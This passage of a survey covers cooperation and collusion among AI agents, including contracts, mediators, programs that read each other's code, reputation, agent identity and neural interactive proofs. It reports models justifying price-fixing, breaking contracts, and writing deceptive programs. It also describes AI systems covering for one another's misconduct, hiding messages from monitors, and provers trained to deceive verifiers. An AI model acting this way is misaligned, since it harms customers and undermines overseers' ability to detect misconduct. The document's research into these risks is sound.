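The models often know or suspect that the business isn't real, which could distort the results in either direction. Opus 4.8 sometimes justified price-fixing by saying that the simulation allowed it, so it might hesitate to overcharge real people. At other times it refused to collude because the simulation might punish it, so it might be less careful where it expected no punishment. Fable 5.2 recalled from a paper about the benchmark that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes.

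Tests with real money would remove some of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The early results include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Businesses this small have little to gain from a cartel, so these results can't yet show whether the models would form one when real customers have to pay for it.

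## Enforceable agreements, reputation and proof

In the vending machine simulation, an agent could break any deal without penalty. Better rules can make it profitable for even a selfish agent to keep a deal, so its partners don't have to trust it as much. The agents still have to learn which agreements to sign and what evidence to accept.

### Contracts between learning agents

Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays t points to the cooperator.

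| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| Agent defects | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

A transfer t of more than 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better when t exceeds 2. If the partner defects, the agent gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so t only has to exceed 1.

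The contract also changes what independent learners learn. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of the agent's payoff in its own probability of cooperating was −(1 + q) without the contract. It is now

t − 1 − q,

which is positive for every q once t exceeds 2. The same learners that drifted into defection now drift into cooperation. With t at 2.5, an agent that cooperates gets at least 2.5 against any counterpart, so it is no longer exploitable. Both agents gain by signing, since they get 3 instead of 1, and if both cooperate, neither ever pays the transfer. But the payment has to be reliable. If it goes through only half the time, the contract needs a transfer of more than 4.

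Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested whether agents can learn to use contracts that transfer reward between them according to what they do. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. The agents can still choose any action, but the simulator makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can avoid them.

The researchers used five environments, each with two, four and eight agents.

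| Environment | Dilemma | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Each agent gains by leaving investment to others | Agents pay for what they don't invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back slowly where few are left | Agents pay for picking in sparse areas |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
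| Emergency Merge | Cars hold up an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it |

In Emergency Merge, the cars lose time by giving way, so they would not agree to it without compensation. The ambulance loses 100 points per step of delay and each car loses only 1, so the ambulance can easily compensate them.

An ordinary learning algorithm could handle contracts in the simple games. In the harder ones, agents probably settled on poor contracts before learning how others would behave under good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed MOCA, which splits training into two phases. The agents first learn to play under randomly drawn contracts. MOCA then freezes this behaviour and trains them only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

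In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible joint reward at all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA nearly always did at least as well as a central controller that chose everyone's actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, which hardly posed a dilemma because there were enough apples for both. In the public goods game, MOCA did worse than the controller. Letting agents give each other reward without a contract did not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that already has what it wants has no reason to give any. The contracts had only one adjustable number, so the agents learned only how much reward to transfer. The researchers wrote the rest of the contract by hand for each game, including which behavior the transfer was for.

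Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that, if contracts can be detailed enough and everyone sees the whole game, agents that act in their own interest at every stage will maximise the total reward. However, the proposer gets the entire gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could require its partner to transfer 2 points on signing, which leaves the partner with the 1 point it would have had without a contract and gives the proposer 5. The proof requires that only one agent can propose a contract. If several can, the total may fall short of the maximum, and limiting the transfers to make them fairer may also reduce it.

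Later work extended the approach to agents that hire others. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such a method converges, and adds small extra payments to discourage deviations when learning is imperfect. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a principal could recruit up to five cleaners for five apple harvesters and tax the harvest. The harvesters collected more apples than they did without cleaners, but high taxes slowed their learning because they kept less of the reward.

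### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues let language models write their own contracts. Each model proposed one, the models voted, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it.

They also tested mediators, third parties that can play on an agent's behalf. Suppose a mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it, but defects if only one does. An agent that delegates then never does worse than one that plays for itself. If the other player has delegated, delegating too earns the agent 3, while playing for itself earns at most 1. If the other player has not delegated, the mediator defects, which is the best reply. This requires no payments, but both players must trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

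The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, averaged over four social dilemmas. The last column shows the result in a simulated population whose users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

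Some models benefited more from contracts than others. GPT-4o gained 45% of what it would have gained from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning gained 114%, which is possible only at other players' expense. Good contracts were also harder to write in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In a game where one player must trust the other to share a return, most models' proposals met this standard only 50–67% of the time.

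The software carried out these contracts automatically. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and had to honour them themselves, but they broke them when it was convenient. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or giving the agents a reason to expect further dealings, made violations less common but often reduced the agents' earnings considerably. The agents also gained less from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and they failed to provide for events that might change what each side should do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents bargained poorly when the two sides were in different positions.

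Whoever enforces a contract has to control the payments and see who broke the terms. In business, that may mean opening order books or delivery records to an outsider. Enforceable contracts can also sustain a cartel if the fine for undercutting is larger than the gain. Such a fine would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting its rivals by a cent. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but payment software will carry them out unless its operator screens them.

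### Programs that read each other

An agent can also commit itself by letting others inspect the program that will act for it. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes two such programs. One, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so cooperation is stable even in a single round. But renaming one variable in only one copy would end cooperation, because the two programs would no longer be identical.

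DupocBot is less fragile. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two copies meet, since each needs a proof about the other. Let S be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so S is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

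Proofs about ordinary programs are much harder to find. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

Language models can predict what a program will do without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

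Cooperation can survive errors at this rate. Suppose each agent cooperates only if it judges the other's program to be like its own, and its judgement is wrong with probability e. Two such agents earn 3 − e − e² each on average in a single round, while a program that always defects earns 1 + 4e against one of them. Defecting earns more only if e exceeds about 0.37. A program written to mislead its reader could push the error rate above that level.

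Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write and revise programs under three instructions: to cooperate without deceiving, to deceive where useful, or simply to maximise its payoff. The deceptive programs included feints but did not clearly beat their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so open code did not guarantee honest play. After the first version, the programs used the opponent's code much less and relied more on the history of play, so much of the cooperation may have been ordinary reciprocity.

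Glass replaces code with short strategies in plain language. A language model reads two players' strategies and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally with the second or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, "always take" finished last and "always share" second to last. The winner shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The payoffs favored cooperation because each extra unit was worth less than the one before. With 60 units at stake, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

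Agents usually know only part of how others work. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would want to cooperate with. They then simulated populations in which the higher-earning programs spread. When programs required 80% confidence, every population ended in defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity, and in full cooperation if it removed 48%. When programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. Whether there is a single sharp threshold depends partly on an unsolved mathematical question about the length of proofs, but whatever the answer, full cooperation appears when programs have enough information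 about their opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a model of collusion. If AI systems are supposed to report one another's misconduct but can read one another well enough, each can stay silent on condition that the others do. A developer may therefore want to limit what such systems can learn about each other.

Someone also has to guarantee that the program on display is the one that runs. For a language model, the program includes its prompt, memory and tools, and displaying all of this can reveal the owner's secrets. If a buyer's agent contains the rule "pay up to $200", a seller that reads it will ask for $200.

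### Reputation and the choice of partners

A reputation is a record of past behaviour that helps agents decide how to treat a stranger. Suppose agents refuse to deal with anyone who has a bad record, and a refused agent gets 1 point, as it would under mutual defection. An agent gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 points each time it is later refused. If future rounds count as much as the current one, defecting leaves the agent worse off once it leads to more than one refusal.

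Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) found that selfish agents that could choose their partners learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the rest. But a record of past behaviour alone may not be enough. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which learners failed to cooperate even with a central reputation scheme that should have worked in theory. One likely difficulty is that agents have no reason to keep a good record until others have learned to pay attention to it.

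In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents also learned how to rate their neighbours. Defection brought higher rewards at first, but cooperation overtook it as the ratings improved, and cooperators formed clusters. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) finds that reputation works mainly by changing how learners weigh information about others.

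Language models have gained less from reputation than from repeated contact. Tewolde and colleagues gave models a new partner every round and showed them what that partner had done in its last three rounds. The models achieved 32% of the possible gain, compared with 59% when they kept the same partner. When they were also given information about the partner's earlier partners, they achieved only 23%. In theory, this information should help, because it can distinguish an agent that defected to punish a defector from one that defected unprovoked. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

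Agents can also punish defectors directly. A sanction that takes more than 2 points from a defector removes its gain, but the punisher usually loses something too. An agent that will never meet the defector again has no selfish reason to accept that loss, so each agent would rather leave the punishment to others.

All these methods fail if an agent can easily escape its record. In whitewashing, an agent with a bad reputation abandons its identity and returns under a new one. If it gains 2 points from each partner it cheats and can cheat ten partners before the first complaint appears, it comes out ahead whenever the entry fee for a new identity is below 20 points. A higher fee would stop this, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. A deposit returned after a period of good conduct would be easier on them.

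An agent can also use false identities to praise itself. If it has cheated ten real customers, it can create 90 fake ones that report good service and so reach a 90% approval rating. A rival can also file false complaints against an honest agent. A registry could make both attacks more expensive by accepting reports only from parties to a recorded payment, but it would then have a record of who trades with whom. A cartel could also use an accurate registry to find and exclude members that cut their prices.

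### Identity across organisations

Within one company, an administrator can give every agent an identity and shut down those that misbehave. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts this with agents from different organisations, which may have no common protocols or oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists identity registries, shared logs, reputation systems and payment systems as the infrastructure that agents need to work together.

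Several recent designs focus on identity. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) proposes that each agent control an identifier anchored in a shared ledger, and that third parties sign credentials stating, for example, what the agent may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains how an agent could prove to another organisation that it acts for a particular user. The agent exchanges its digital pass for one that the other organisation accepts. The new pass still names the original user, so an auditor can trace the request back through every organisation involved.

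*InterSAGE* (2026) ties an agent's identity to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. Agents also sign records of their actions, so they can't later deny what they did. But a signed message can still be false or result from a prompt injection.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, cites Salib and Goldstein's distinction between thin identification, which connects an AI's actions to the people behind it, and thick identification, which treats the AI itself as a lasting entity. Thin identification is probably more useful against whitewashing, because the owner keeps the bad record however often it replaces the agent. It also gives a cheated party someone to sue. A lasting identity for the agent is harder to define when its owner can copy the agent or change the underlying model.

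Linking every action to an owner reduces the owner's privacy, since counterparties could infer much of the owner's business from its agents' dealings. An agent could limit this by showing only the credentials a transaction requires. Strong identities could also help a cartel keep out investigators posing as members.

### Learning to check a stronger agent's claims

Identity and reputation help an agent decide whom to believe, while a proof lets it check a claim directly. In an interactive proof, a trustworthy but limited verifier questions a more powerful prover that it does not trust.

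Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and the verifier can't check this alone. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. The prover can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of answering ten such questions correctly is 1 in 1,024. The verifier can therefore catch a false claim without being able to solve the problem itself.

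People designed that line of questioning. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained neural networks to develop their own. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim if the prover helps, and nearly always reject a false one whatever the prover says. Let a be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and b its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The training objectives are

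verifier: minimise a + b

prover: minimise a − b.

The prover therefore tries to get the verifier to accept every claim, by helping it when the claim is true and trying to deceive it when the claim is false. When choosing its strategy, the verifier has to anticipate the best deception the prover could learn in response. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, up to a small tolerance, the strategies that solve this game are exactly the valid proof systems. A simplified version of the verifier's training rule is the same as LOLA's, since both account for how one agent's policy affects what the other learns.

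In the first experiment, a verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten nodes each had the same structure. By questioning the prover, it learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly. One simple method is to pick a node in one network and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. When the prover could make only one statement and the verifier could not ask questions, accuracy did not improve.

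In the second experiment, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification, with the stronger GPT-4o as prover. The researchers had inserted a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters, into half of the programs. After eight rounds of training, questioning one prover or two separate provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Questioning provers also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, and two provers reduced it most.

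The real benefit of questioning is probably smaller than 11%, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs. When the researchers corrected this in training, its accuracy rose considerably. The theory also concerns the worst case, but Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced training methods it requires, so a developer would still have to freeze the finished verifier and train a new prover against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their negotiators. Training also requires claims that the developer already knows to be true or false, which are hard to obtain for the tasks where people most need help.

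A proof can also protect private information. In the zero-knowledge version of the method, another neural network tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. If the imitation is good enough, the verifier has learned nothing from the conversation beyond the answer. The prover earns reward for making the conversation easier to imitate, and in the experiment with networks of dots, conversations tended to reveal less as this reward grew. In principle, a buyer's agent could use such a proof to show that it can pay a price without revealing its limit. But cartel members could also prove to one another that they had charged the agreed price, without showing their accounts to each other or to an investigator.

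A verifier can reject a claim, but something else has to enforce the rejection, such as a payment system that releases money only for code that passes the check. With two provers, someone also has to stop them from communicating while the verifier questions them, which is difficult with language models because they can hide messages in ordinary text. The training also rewards the prover for every false claim the verifier accepts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that systems trained to be this persuasive could also manipulate people, so a developer who needs only the verifier may be better off not deploying the prover.
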